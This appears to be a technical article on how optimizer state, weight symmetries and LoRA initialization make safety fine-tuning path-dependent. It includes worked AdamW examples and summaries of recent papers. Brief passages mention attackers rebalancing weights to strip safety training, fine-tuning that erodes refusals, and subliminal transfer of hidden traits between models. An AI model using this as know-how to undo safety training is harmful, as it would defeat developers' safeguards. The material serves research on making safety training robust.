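# Hidden optimizer state and path dependence in safety fine-tuning

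## What decides where a fine-tuning run ends?

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. In pretraining, developers first set these weights by running the model over trillions of tokens of text and adjusting them so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. A pretrained model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Safety fine-tuning is further, much shorter training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends.

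Developers fine-tune models with example answers, preference pairs or rewards, and often use all of them in turn. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect good answers and train the model to reproduce them. The objective in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too readily, adds a term for refusing harmful prompts, weighted by α, to a term for answering harmless prompts normally, weighted by 1 − α. A larger α puts more emphasis on safety and may make the model somewhat less useful.

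Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes safety training in which the preferred answer can be a refusal and the rejected one harmful content. The common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a fixed reference model as the baseline. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model assigns each a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with supervised examples and reinforcement learning on human rankings. *RISA* (2026) notes in its short history that DPO removes the separate reward model.

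All these methods run the same loop. The training program takes a small batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that training is meant to lower. It then computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. The optimizer adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. A seed is the number that initializes the program's random number generators, so it determines the initial random weights, the order of the data, or both. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so its seed mostly determines the order of the data.

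Many developers do not adjust all the weights. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds the product of two small trainable matrices, B times A. B normally starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before, whatever random values A holds. *LoRA* (2021) reported that the method reduced the number of trainable parameters by up to 10,000-fold for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

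*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives an example of the scale of a real run. The paper, which studies whether one can detect a document in a model's training data, re-ran the official recipe for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the institute AI2 with about a billion weights. The recipe is general post-training, with reinforcement learning on mathematics and instruction-following, so it only illustrates the stages here.

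| Stage | Data | Peak learning rate | Length | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 861,812 examples, two passes | 0.00003 | 13,466 updates | 1 |
| DPO | 371,767 pairs, one pass | 0.0000025 | 2,905 updates | 111 |
| Reinforcement learning, two stages | 29,689 prompts, then 7,499 | 0.0000005 | 2,604 steps per stage | 1 |

### Function, weights and training state

The phrase "the model" can mean several things, and much confusion about fine-tuning comes from sliding between them.

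The network function is the mapping from inputs to output probabilities, which users interact with and benchmarks measure. The weights are the numbers that produce this function, and different weights can produce exactly the same one. For example, swapping two interchangeable units within a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. The training state is everything that determines the next training step, and the weights are only part of it.

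*Fiber Fingerprints of Hidden Learning-State Dynamics* (Wang, 2026), a theoretical paper with experiments on LoRA fine-tuning, gives the fullest list of what decides where a run ends. The list below follows Wang's but adds the numerical settings, which Wang partly counts as fixed context.

| Part of the training state | What it does |
|---|---|
| Weights | Fix the network function, and the point at which the program computes the next gradient |
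| First moment, m | A running average of past gradients; gives the step its direction |
| Second moment, v | A running average of past squared gradients; scales the step separately for each weight |
| Step counters | Enter the optimizer's formula and locate the run on its schedule |
| Learning-rate schedule | Sets the learning rate at each step, often rising briefly and then falling |
| Gradient buffers and loss scaling | Hold partial sums when a batch needs several passes; keep tiny gradients from rounding to zero |
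| Random-number state | Decides the next random draws, such as sampled answers in reinforcement learning |
| Data order and position | Decide which examples come next |
| Numerical settings | Set the precision and the software routines, and with them how the hardware rounds each result |

The architecture, the frozen weights, the data and the chosen settings stay fixed while this state changes. The written settings don't always match the ones a run uses. In the OLMo 2 re-run, the configuration file set the strength of one auxiliary loss term to 0.00001, but the trainer never passed the value on and used its default, which was ten times larger.

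Most of the state is optimizer memory. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) lists the contents of a checkpoint, the saved copy from which a run can resume, for a model with 166.7 billion weights. The weights take 621 GiB, and each of the optimizer's two moments takes another 621 GiB. Step counters, data position, random-number state and configuration together take less than a tenth of a GiB, but they matter despite their size because they determine which examples the run processes next.

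Developers routinely drop parts of the training state between stages. The mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, between pretraining and fine-tuning, loaded the pretrained weights and stored optimizer moments, but it reset the step counter and data position to zero and did not restore the random-number state. The settings for later stages list only a model as the starting point. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) describes importing a checkpoint without its moments as a common workflow. Outsiders usually have even less of the state. Open-weight releases include the final checkpoint, whereas fully open projects such as *Olmo 3* (2025) also publish data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Someone with only the final weights can reproduce the model's current behavior, apart from rounding, but cannot take the step that the original run would have taken next.

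### One step of AdamW

Most of the runs in question use AdamW, a version of the optimizer Adam. For step t, let g be the gradient, θ the weight, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the two averages forget, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, the implementation in a standard training library, both moments start at zero and each step computes

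$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t$$

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\lambda\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The first two lines update the moments. The third line corrects their bias by division, because averages that start at zero are too small early on. After many steps the divisors approach 1 and the correction disappears. The last line updates the weight. The term with λ is weight decay, which steadily pulls the weight toward zero.

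*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW to fix a problem in common libraries, which added weight decay to the gradient. The decay then passed through the moments, so weights with a history of large gradients decayed too little. AdamW keeps decay out of the moments. The original version and PyTorch's differ in one respect, so "AdamW with weight decay 0.01" does not fully specify a run. PyTorch multiplies the decay by the learning rate, while the original multiplies it only by a schedule factor. With PyTorch's defaults (η = 0.001, λ = 0.01), a weight shrinks by one part in 100,000 per step. With the same λ and a schedule factor of 1, the original rule shrinks it by one part in 100.

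A small example shows what the moments do. Suppose two copies of a model have the same value for one weight and receive the same gradient for it, g = 1, so lowering the weight lowers the loss. Let β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, ignoring weight decay and ε.

The fresh copy has m = 0 and v = 0. Its first moment becomes 0.1, which bias correction turns into 1, and its corrected second moment is also 1. The weight moves by −η. (Any other positive gradient would have given the same step, because on a fresh start the size of the gradient cancels.)

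The warmed copy has been training for a long time and has a first moment of m = −1 and a second moment of v = 1 from earlier gradients that pointed the other way. After this step, m becomes 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8, and v stays at 1. The weight moves by +0.8η, in the direction that increases the loss.

The step counter matters too. If an engineer restores the warmed moments but resets the counter to zero, bias correction divides the first moment, −0.8, by 0.1 and the second moment, v, by 0.001. The weight then moves by about +0.25η, which is the third different step from the same weight and gradient.

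If the gradient then stays at 1, the warmed copy keeps moving uphill for six steps and turns on the seventh. After fifty steps, its first moment is within about 0.01 of the fresh copy's corrected value, but the two copies' weights are about 18 learning rates apart and stay that far apart under a constant gradient. In a real network the gradient depends on the weights, so later training may close or widen such a gap.

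In an exponential moving average with decay constant β, a gradient's weight halves every log(0.5)/log(β) steps, which is about 7 steps for β = 0.9 and 693 for β = 0.999. The OLMo 2 recipe used these values in fine-tuning for the first and second moments, respectively. If the second moment had been carried into the recipe's DPO stage of 2,905 updates, its weight would have taken almost a quarter of the stage to halve.

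Two copies of a model can take the same step even when their moments differ. Suppose that, late in their runs, one copy has m = 1 and v = 1 after an update, and the other has m = 2 and v = 4. Both have just moved by −η, since 1/√1 = 2/√4. If the next gradient is 1 for both, the copy with the smaller moments moves by −η again and the other by about −0.95η. Wang proves more generally that, for a given Adam state, there is a family of other states that produce the same immediate step but can diverge under later gradients. Comparing only the weights and latest updates of two runs would not reveal this difference in their moments.

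### Path dependence

Path dependence is the degree to which a trained model depends on the route training took as well as on the data and objective. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of where such dependence comes from, start from a precise condition. Training has memory when the current weights and the current batch are not enough to give the probabilities of the next update, so that knowing the history improves the prediction:

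$$P(\Delta\theta_t \mid \theta_t, b_t, \mathcal{H}_t) \neq P(\Delta\theta_t \mid \theta_t, b_t)$$

Here b is the batch and 𝓗 is the history. Once we condition on the full training state, including the optimizer's moments and the data order, the history adds no information. Memory in this sense is the dependence on history that appears when the observer leaves out part of that state.

The survey sorts the sources of path dependence into five groups. Optimizer state fades over tens to hundreds of steps. The data pipeline, which determines when each example appears, acts over whole passes through the data. External stores, such as queues of past examples, and helper networks that guide training matter in some image and self-supervised methods, but much less in ordinary language-model fine-tuning. The fifth source is the parameter path itself, which doesn't depend on stored averages. Because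 a neural network's loss surface is curved, a step on batch A followed by one on batch B generally produces different weights than B followed by A. Resetting the optimizer cannot undo this difference because it is already in the weights.

An auditor can easily inspect and reset one source, the optimizer's moments, if someone saved them. Another source, the training path, leaves no separate buffer to read. To measure one source at a time, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis propose saving the complete state, making two branches that differ in a single component, and feeding both the same batches for one or two half-lives of that component. Both branches then train to the end and are compared on outputs as well as loss, over at least three to five seeds. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis find that few published experiments meet this standard, and that most change the optimizer and the data order together and report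 one headline gain. Their survey supplies a vocabulary and a protocol but does not establish how large the effects are.

A difference between two runs, whatever its source, may fade, as the gap between the two first moments did in the example above. It may also last without deciding the outcome. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) combined parts of the weights of separately trained small networks, then continued training with fresh moments or with those of either parent network. The main results held in every case, and the moments had only a secondary effect.

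A difference can persist in the weights without showing in behaviour. *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (2026) points out that two networks with equal task performance can have different weights and optimizer buffers. Equal benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that two training states match.

Two runs can also end up behaving differently, sometimes even when their average loss is nearly the same. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) took a saved checkpoint of a small language model with 76.8 million weights, changed the weights by a nominal 0.00001, and continued training the original and the altered copy on identical batches. The result depended heavily on the checkpoint. After 1,000 further steps from a stable checkpoint, at step 4,000, the two copies' most likely next token differed in 1 to 1.5% of cases, and 75% of their generated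 texts were identical. From a sensitive checkpoint, at step 2,000, the most likely next token differed in about 27% of cases, and none of the generated texts were identical. In both cases, the average loss on held-out text differed by at most 0.06 nats (the unit of the loss).

Such changes barely show in the loss because many predictions are nearly tied. Swapping the top two candidates in a near-tie hardly changes the average loss, but in generated text every later token depends on the swapped one. This could plausibly affect refusals, since the first few words of an answer often settle whether the model complies. However, Liu and colleagues studied pretraining and did not test refusals. The effect was also much weaker in a model with 1.5 billion weights, where about 2.3% of top predictions differed. It did not fade there either, since the rate of disagreement stayed the same between 200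 and 1,000 steps while the gap in loss halved.

### One checkpoint from one run

A developer usually fine-tunes a model, picks one checkpoint from one run and evaluates it. This is the right way to test whether that checkpoint is fit to release, because users will interact with the same network function. But one run isn't enough to support a claim about the recipe, such as "this safety data produces a model that resists jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The developer can't separate the effect of the data from the effects of the seed, the data order and the discarded optimizer moments. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that jailbreak benchmarks commonly credit one checkpoint's results to its pretraining data and safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*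 (2025) recommends doing several runs despite the cost, even if that means testing fewer models.

A good safety test result also doesn't settle what happens when someone trains the model further, because the test measures the network function, while the next gradient step depends on the whole training state. Customers fine-tune released models and developers update their own, and each new run starts from a particular set of weights, with optimizer moments that are either carried over or reset.

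## Can two models that behave identically learn differently?

Two models that give the same output for every input can still behave differently after the next training step, because the gradient depends on the weights as well as on the function they compute. Neural networks have many function-preserving symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's function exactly the same. Some of these changes have no effect on later training, but others alter the result of the next step.

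Reordering the units within a layer is harmless. Let W₁ hold the layer's incoming weights, W₂ its outgoing weights, and σ the simple function that each unit applies to its input. A permutation matrix P reorders the units, and

$$W_2P^\top\,\sigma(PW_1x)=W_2P^\top P\,\sigma(W_1x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$$

*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) notes that reordering hidden units leaves a network's output unchanged because the activation function σ acts on each unit separately, so the permutation matrix P passes through it and cancels against its transpose. For the same reason, *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026), which designs networks that analyse other networks, treats each hidden layer as an unordered set. Gradients reorder in the same way as the weights, and both plain gradient descent and Adam apply one formula to every weight, so the two copies remain reorderings of each other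 throughout training. This no longer holds if an engineer reorders the units but leaves the optimizer's moments in place, because the moved units then get other units' histories.

A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so relu(cz) = c·relu(z) for any positive c. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, applied 200 random rescalings of this kind to a small trained network, and the outputs changed by about 10⁻¹⁷ on average, which is rounding error.

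### One step from two starting points

The smallest case has two weights. Let f = a·relu(wx), with input x = 1, target 2, loss ½(f − 2)² and learning rate 0.1. When w is positive, the gradient is (f − 2)w with respect to a and (f − 2)a with respect to w.

| Start | f before | Gradient for a | Gradient for w | Weights after one step | f after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, w = 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | a = 1.1, w = 1.1 | 1.21 |
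| a = 0.5, w = 2 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 | a = 0.7, w = 2.05 | 1.435 |

Both models start with the same function, see the same example and use the same learning rate, but the second moves about twice as far toward the target. Multiplying out the step shows why. With r = 2 − f for the remaining error,

$$f_{\text{new}} = f + \eta r\,(a^2+w^2) + \eta^2r^2\,aw$$

Rescaling keeps aw fixed but changes a² + w², which is 2 for the first model and 4.25 for the second. The sum is smallest when the two weights are equal, so any imbalance makes f move faster. It can also make f overshoot the target, as when the same step from a = 0.1 and w = 10 takes f to 11.01.

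Adam narrows this gap but does not close it. Its first step moves each weight by the learning rate, so the balanced model again reaches 1.21 and the other reaches 0.6 × 2.1 = 1.26. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* derives the gap after one such step between a model whose two weights are both 1 and its rescaled copy as η(c + 1/c − 2), which gives 0.05 for c = 2 and 0.81 for c = 10. For the models to stay equivalent, the enlarged weight would have to move c times as far and the shrunken one 1/c times as far. AdamW would do this only if each rescaled weight's learning rate were multiplied by that weight's scaling factor and its ε and weight decay were divided by the same factor. The paper proves that no standard optimizer, including gradient descent, AdamW and Lion, keeps a model and its rescaled copy equivalent under a shared learning rate.

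### Rescaling in larger networks

Most current language models don't use plain ReLU units, but they have pairs of matrices that can be rescaled in the same way without changing the output. In attention, the part of a transformer that combines information across tokens, the model compares "queries" with "keys" through a product of two matrices. Doubling one and halving the other leaves every comparison unchanged. The value and output matrices form another such pair, as do two of the three matrices in the SwiGLU layers of many recent models, but layers that use the GELU function have no such pair.

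*Same Function, Different Trajectory* rescaled matrix pairs in a saved checkpoint of a model with 123.8 million weights and then resumed training. The loss on held-out text barely changed at the restart, but by the end of training, the edited model's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) was 3.78 ± 0.42 higher than that of the unedited control. Rebalancing the pairs during training brought it within 0.02 of the control. Rebalancing made almost no difference in models without an imposed imbalance. The experiment is good evidence that an edit that barely changes a checkpoint's loss can damage later training, but it gives little reason to think that this is much of a problem in ordinary checkpoints.

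A well-chosen rescaling can also help training. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) starts from the products of weights along each path through a ReLU network, which rescaling does not change. In the two-weight example, the only such product is aw, and a² + w² determines how fast it moves. The method rescales the network before training so that the products move as closely as possible to how they would if the optimizer adjusted them directly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, it reached the baseline's accuracy in 1.5 times fewer passes through the data. Terin instead added a penalty that keeps incoming and outgoing weights similar in size. At a learning rate of 0.02, the penalized network trained stably and the ordinary one did not, but the penalized network had a higher error than ordinary training at smaller learning rates.

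A developer could use the symmetry to release badly scaled weights, which would slow fine-tuning but not stop an attacker from removing the safety training. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) rejects this defence because an attacker can measure the size of the weights in each layer, spot the imbalance and rebalance them.

### Which neuron learns a feature

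Rescaling can also determine where in a network a new feature ends up. A ReLU neuron's contribution to the output depends only on the direction of its incoming weight vector w, which determines what it responds to, and the product q = a‖w‖, which scales its response. In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, Tongxi Wang (2026; not the Wang of *Fiber Fingerprints*) compared neurons that had the same direction and q but differed in the imbalance δ = a² − ‖w‖².

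In the limit of very small gradient steps, δ never changes during training. The strength q changes at a rate proportional to √(δ² + 4q²), which is the same for δ and −δ. But the direction turns at a rate proportional to a/‖w‖, which is large when δ is positive and small when it is negative.

In the main experiment, eight identical neurons, each with strength 1/8, learned a single target feature. When all eight had the same imbalance, they turned toward the feature and kept equal shares of it. Tongxi Wang then gave one neuron an imbalance of +32 and the other seven −32, which didn't change the initial outputs. According to the formula, the first neuron's direction initially turned about 65,500 times as readily as the others'. Only that neuron learned the feature, and the other seven's contributions shrank to zero, but both networks ended with the same function.

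The slower neurons never catch up because all eight learn from the same remaining error. The fast neuron removes that error before the others have rotated much, so little is left to turn them. Tongxi Wang proves that the slower neurons' total rotation after that point is at most of order 1/δ².

A test with two target features gave similar results. In all 20 seeds, moving the positive imbalances from neurons 1 and 4 to neurons 2 and 3 also moved the learned features to those neurons. Scale didn't override everything, though, since the remaining neurons could keep part of the second feature when both favoured neurons began near the first.

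The two eight-neuron networks would pass the same tests before and after training, but deleting one particular neuron after training would remove the whole feature from one network and an eighth of it from the other. The full proof covers two-layer networks with a large imbalance, trained by plain gradient descent on random Gaussian inputs. Weight decay applied equally to both sets of weights shrinks the imbalance exponentially. For deeper ReLU networks without normalization layers, Tongxi Wang proves only that rescaling changes the relative speeds at which incoming and outgoing weights turn. The result shows that networks with identical behaviour can have very different histories, but not how often this happens in a language model.

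### LoRA's random start

LoRA is the case closest to everyday safety fine-tuning. It trains two matrices, B and A, and *HRP* (2025) notes that only their product affects the model's behavior. For any invertible matrix R, replacing B and A with BR and R⁻¹A leaves that product unchanged, because BR·R⁻¹A = BA, so the two versions start out behaving identically. If R is a rotation, they stay equivalent under plain gradient descent, because the gradients rotate too. They do not stay equivalent under Adam, because it scales each gradient entry separately. If R stretches some directions more than others, the two versions diverge even under plain gradient descent.

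At the start of training the freedom is greater still. B is zero, so every possible A gives the same function, and the seed determines which A the run gets. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix. By the chain rule, the gradient for B is GAᵀ and the gradient for A is BᵀG, which is zero because B is zero. (LoRA also multiplies BA by a constant, left out here.) After one plain gradient step,

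$$B_1=-\eta\,GA^\top,\qquad A_1=A,\qquad \Delta W=B_1A_1=-\eta\,GA^\top A$$

Full fine-tuning would have changed the weights by −ηG. LoRA multiplies this change by AᵀA, which removes everything outside the directions spanned by the rows of A. With rank 8 and a layer with 4,096 inputs, A spans only eight directions, and a random set of eight captures on average 0.2% of the gradient's squared length. Averaged over all draws of A, the first step points the same way as full fine-tuning, so the randomness doesn't favour any direction in advance. But a developer trains with only one draw, which limits the first step to that draw's eight directions.

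Take a layer with two inputs, one output and rank 1, and let G = (1, 1). The draw A = (1, 0) gives a first step of −η(1, 0), and the draw A = (0, 1) gives −η(0, 1). Suppose the first input were active on requests about weapons and the second on requests about fraud. The same batch of refusal examples would then first change how the model handles weapons requests under the first draw, and fraud requests under the second. Real features don't match single inputs this closely, but the algebra is the same.

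Under Adam, the first step moves every entry of B by the learning rate in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient, so ΔW = −η·sign(GAᵀ)A. The change still lies in the directions spanned by A, but Adam discards the relative size of the entries of GAᵀ, so entries of B with small gradients move as much as those with large ones. Adam also starts changing A sooner. Once B is slightly different from zero, A receives a tiny gradient. Plain gradient descent turns this into a tiny step, while Adam scales it up to nearly a full learning rate, provided the gradient is large compared with ε. Even then, if the entries of A are around 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.0001, A needs roughly a hundred steps in a consistent direction to change by its own size.

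The derivation proves that the draw of A matters early on, but its effect on the finished model has to be measured, and the available measurements are indirect. Freezing A for the whole run should give the draw its greatest influence, because the adapter then can't leave the directions it started with. *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (2024) froze A with three ways of generating it and reported average accuracies of 91.5%, 91.8% and 92.2% on QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question. It concluded that the differences were too small to show which was best. *LoRA-FA* (2023) also froze A, in a model with 8 billion weights, and reported scores of 75.6 with Gaussian entries and 74.9 with uniform ones. Both papers compared methods of drawing A rather than repeated draws from the same method.

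Other experiments found clearer effects of the starting point. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* (2025) found that a smaller initial scale led to lower final loss and higher accuracy in image models. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) found that swapping the two matrices' initializations, so that A started at zero and B at random values, also reversed the pattern of differences between the learned matrices.

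*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) retrained a model with 7 billion weights using QLoRA, a form of LoRA with a compressed base model, on four sizes of training set with three new seeds each. The examples in each set stayed fixed, so the seed changed only the starting values of LoRA's A matrix, the data order, dropout (the random switching-off of units) and other random draws. Changing the seed flipped the result on 6.2% of the test items. With the original seed, the error rate seemed to fall from 4.9% to 3.5% as the training set grew, but the averages over the new seeds stayed near 4% at every size.

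None of these experiments varied the draw of A alone, and none measured refusals, so the effect of the draw on safety training is still unmeasured. For ordinary tasks, the evidence suggests differences of around a percentage point or less in average score, though individual answers change more often than such a small difference would suggest. The effect on safety training would be easy to measure by using one seed for A and another for everything else.

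### Rotated coordinates and lost refusals

One experiment does connect safety to the coordinates used to represent a model's weights. Models often refuse fewer harmful requests after customers fine-tune them for an unrelated task, and a common defence is to freeze the weights that matter most for safety. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, applied this defence in rotated coordinates. They ran harmful prompts paired with refusals through the model, computed a rotation U from the activations entering each layer, and rewrote the layer's weight matrix W as WU. The rotation changes the numbers the optimizer adjusts but not the function the model computes. They then froze the 10% of the new coefficients with the largest gradients on safety data and fine-tuned the rest.

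| Fine-tuning of safety-trained Llama-2-7B | Average score over four kinds of attack (lower is safer) |
|---|---|
| Nothing frozen | 53.84 |
| 10% frozen, original coordinates | 33.95 |
| 30% frozen, original coordinates | 21.44 |
| 50% frozen, original coordinates | 18.43 |
| 10% frozen, rotated coordinates | 14.67 |

Freezing a tenth of the coefficients in the rotated coordinates preserved more safety than freezing half of them in the original ones. With plain gradient descent and nothing frozen, the rotation would have made no difference. The rotation matters here because freezing treats each coordinate separately, as Adam also does. Kim and colleagues chose their coordinates using safety data, so the table shows how much a good choice of coordinates can help, not the effect of an arbitrary one.

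### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, what one model learns from another seems to depend on how their weights are related. In the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues trained a "teacher" model to favour a certain animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the animal and fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, and the student came to favour the same animal. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different starting models, which suggested that a shared initialization was necessary.

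The theory behind this takes one step of algebra. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights and training moves the teacher by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the observed outputs with respect to the weights. The two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ. A student that reduces the squared difference takes the step ηJᵀJΔ, and

$$\Delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\Delta)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

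so the student never moves away from the teacher, even if the outputs have nothing to do with the trait. A student with other weights has a different J, and the guarantee disappears. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem is local: it covers the first step near the shared start but not a whole training run.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer runs in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned the digits. The student started from the same initial weights and trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random-noise images. Over 100 seeds, it averaged 55% accuracy on real digits, where chance is 10%. The student's gradient pointed very slightly toward better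 digit classification on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component of the gradient, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs just as well. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced the digit result with plain gradient descent, so the result doesn't depend on Adam's moments.

Newer evidence shows that language models don't need a shared initialization for subliminal learning. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with Pythia-160M, a small open model available with different initial weights and data orders. They had to retrain two versions because the released models with supposedly different initial weights had the same ones. The table gives the share of students that favoured the target animal more than every control student did, and how much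 more likely students were to name it than their matched controls.

| Teacher and student | Share above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer occurred in every condition but was far stronger within the same model. In a second model family, OLMo, sharing the initial weights gave no advantage over sharing the pretraining data. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of sampled numbers, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. Tang and colleagues also found transfer under full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent. This is evidence against earlier claims, reported in *Subliminal Steering* (2026), that the effect needs Adam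 or LoRA.

Subliminal learning thus supports the idea that a model's response to training depends on its internals, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because models with different initializations differ in behaviour as well as weights. A test that did would train two students on the same teacher's numbers after giving them different weights that compute the same function, for example by rescaling one student's weights without changing its outputs.

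### Using future training as the test

Qinyou Wang's *Fiber Fingerprints* turns the question of this section into a definition. Start with a declared measurement of present behaviour, such as a model's outputs on a fixed set of prompts. All training states that give the same result form a present-behaviour class. A probe is a short, fixed course of further training followed by a measurement. Two states x and y are predictively equivalent if every declared probe q gives the same response Σ for both:

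$$x\sim y\iff \Sigma_q(x)=\Sigma_q(y)\ \text{ for every probe } q$$

In the two-weight example, the weights (1, 1) and (0.5, 2) behave identically now but learn differently. A probe that takes one gradient step toward 2 and then reads f gives 1.21 for the first pair and 1.435 for the second. No probe can distinguish two copies of a network that differ only in the order of their units, provided the optimizer's moments are reordered in the same way.

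It follows that two equivalent states remain equivalent if they receive the same training, because that training followed by a probe is itself a probe. It also follows that any summary of the training state that can predict every response and be updated as training continues must distinguish all states that are not equivalent. The summary can treat equivalent states as the same, so an auditor who stores the complete state may keep more than necessary. Which states count as equivalent depends on the declared probes, and the states' responses must match exactly. Matching within a tolerance would not define an equivalence, because A can be close to B and B close to C while A and C are too far apart.

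Qinyou Wang tested parts of the theory on two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, using LoRA and AdamW on three kinds of text, and ran one test on a simplified network. Wang fixed the criteria in advance, and the results include several failures.

| Question | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Does longer training reveal differences beyond those that a declared set of visible learning directions explains? | Supported in both models: after five steps, 15.7% of the squared response lay outside the visible range |
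| Does the path taken between two training states leave a measurable effect? | Not resolved: the estimate was indistinguishable from zero |
| Do order effects grow with the learning rate to the power 3/2 in a ReLU layer on top of a frozen transformer? | Mixed: the measured power was 1.506, but four preset limits were missed by less than 0.0004 |
| Can gradients steer Adam's moments to a different state that gives the same immediate step? | In Mistral for all six seeds tested; in Qwen for none |
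| Do later gradients then expose the difference in moments? | Yes in Mistral, in 12 of 12 tests, but not in a consistent direction |

The Mistral result is the most direct evidence. Pairs of states had the same weights and the same immediate Adam step but different moments. When the later gradients were zero, each pair's weights stayed identical. With real gradients they separated every time, and halving the initial difference halved the separation. But the separations were tiny, between about 6 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, and nobody checked whether they affected the model's answers. The Qwen failure doesn't show that Qwen lacks hidden differences of this kind, because the test used a numerical criterion that depends on the units chosen for the moments and stopped before any later gradients were computed. Experiments that exchange whole sets of moments between runs can test how much such differences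 matter in practice.

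## How much do the optimizer's stored averages matter?

Changing the optimizer's moments, m and v, doesn't change the model's current outputs, so researchers can test the moments' influence in isolation. They pause a run, keep the weights, replace m or v with zeros or with another run's values, and train the altered and unaltered copies on the same batches. Apart from hardware rounding, any later difference between the copies comes from the moments. The effect ranges from almost nothing to reversing which model learns faster. Much of this variation comes from the learning rate and the number of training steps before measurement.

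### Exchanging moments between runs

The clearest exchange, in *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, used a network with 308 weights. The network compressed two noisy signals, A and B, into two numbers and reconstructed both from them, so improving accuracy on one partly reduced accuracy on the other. The researchers used different methods to train two copies to favour A. The first always received a clear version of A and a poor version of B. The second received a clear version of A in half of its batches and a clear version of B in the other half, but its loss weighted errors on A at 0.8 and errors on B at 0.2.

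By the end, the two networks reconstructed the signals equally well, within tolerances the researchers had fixed in advance. Both then received ten updates that favoured B. The table gives the average shift in relative accuracy from A toward B over 40 seeds.

| Moments at the start of the ten updates | First network's shift | Second network's shift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each network's own | 0.362 | 0.165 | 0.197 |
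| First moments exchanged | 0.362 | 0.164 | 0.198 |
| Second moments exchanged | 0.195 | 0.322 | −0.127 |
| Both moments and the step counter reset | 0.157 | 0.147 | 0.010 |

Exchanging m between the networks made almost no difference, while exchanging v reversed which network shifted further. Adam divides each update by the square root of v, so a small v produces large steps. In the first network, the gradients for the two signals pointed in nearly opposite directions and mostly cancelled, which kept the squared gradients, and therefore v, small. Its average step multiplier was almost twice the second network's. Forcing both networks to take steps of equal length removed 84% of the original difference. Exchanging v still reduced what was left, because v also determines which weights move most.

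The first network's lead peaked after 10 to 20 updates and was close to zero after 500. With β₂ = 0.999, gradients from before the switch still made up about 40% of the weight in v by then. The slower network caught up because both networks were approaching the same solution. With the much shorter memory of β₂ = 0.9, exchanging v no longer reversed the result.

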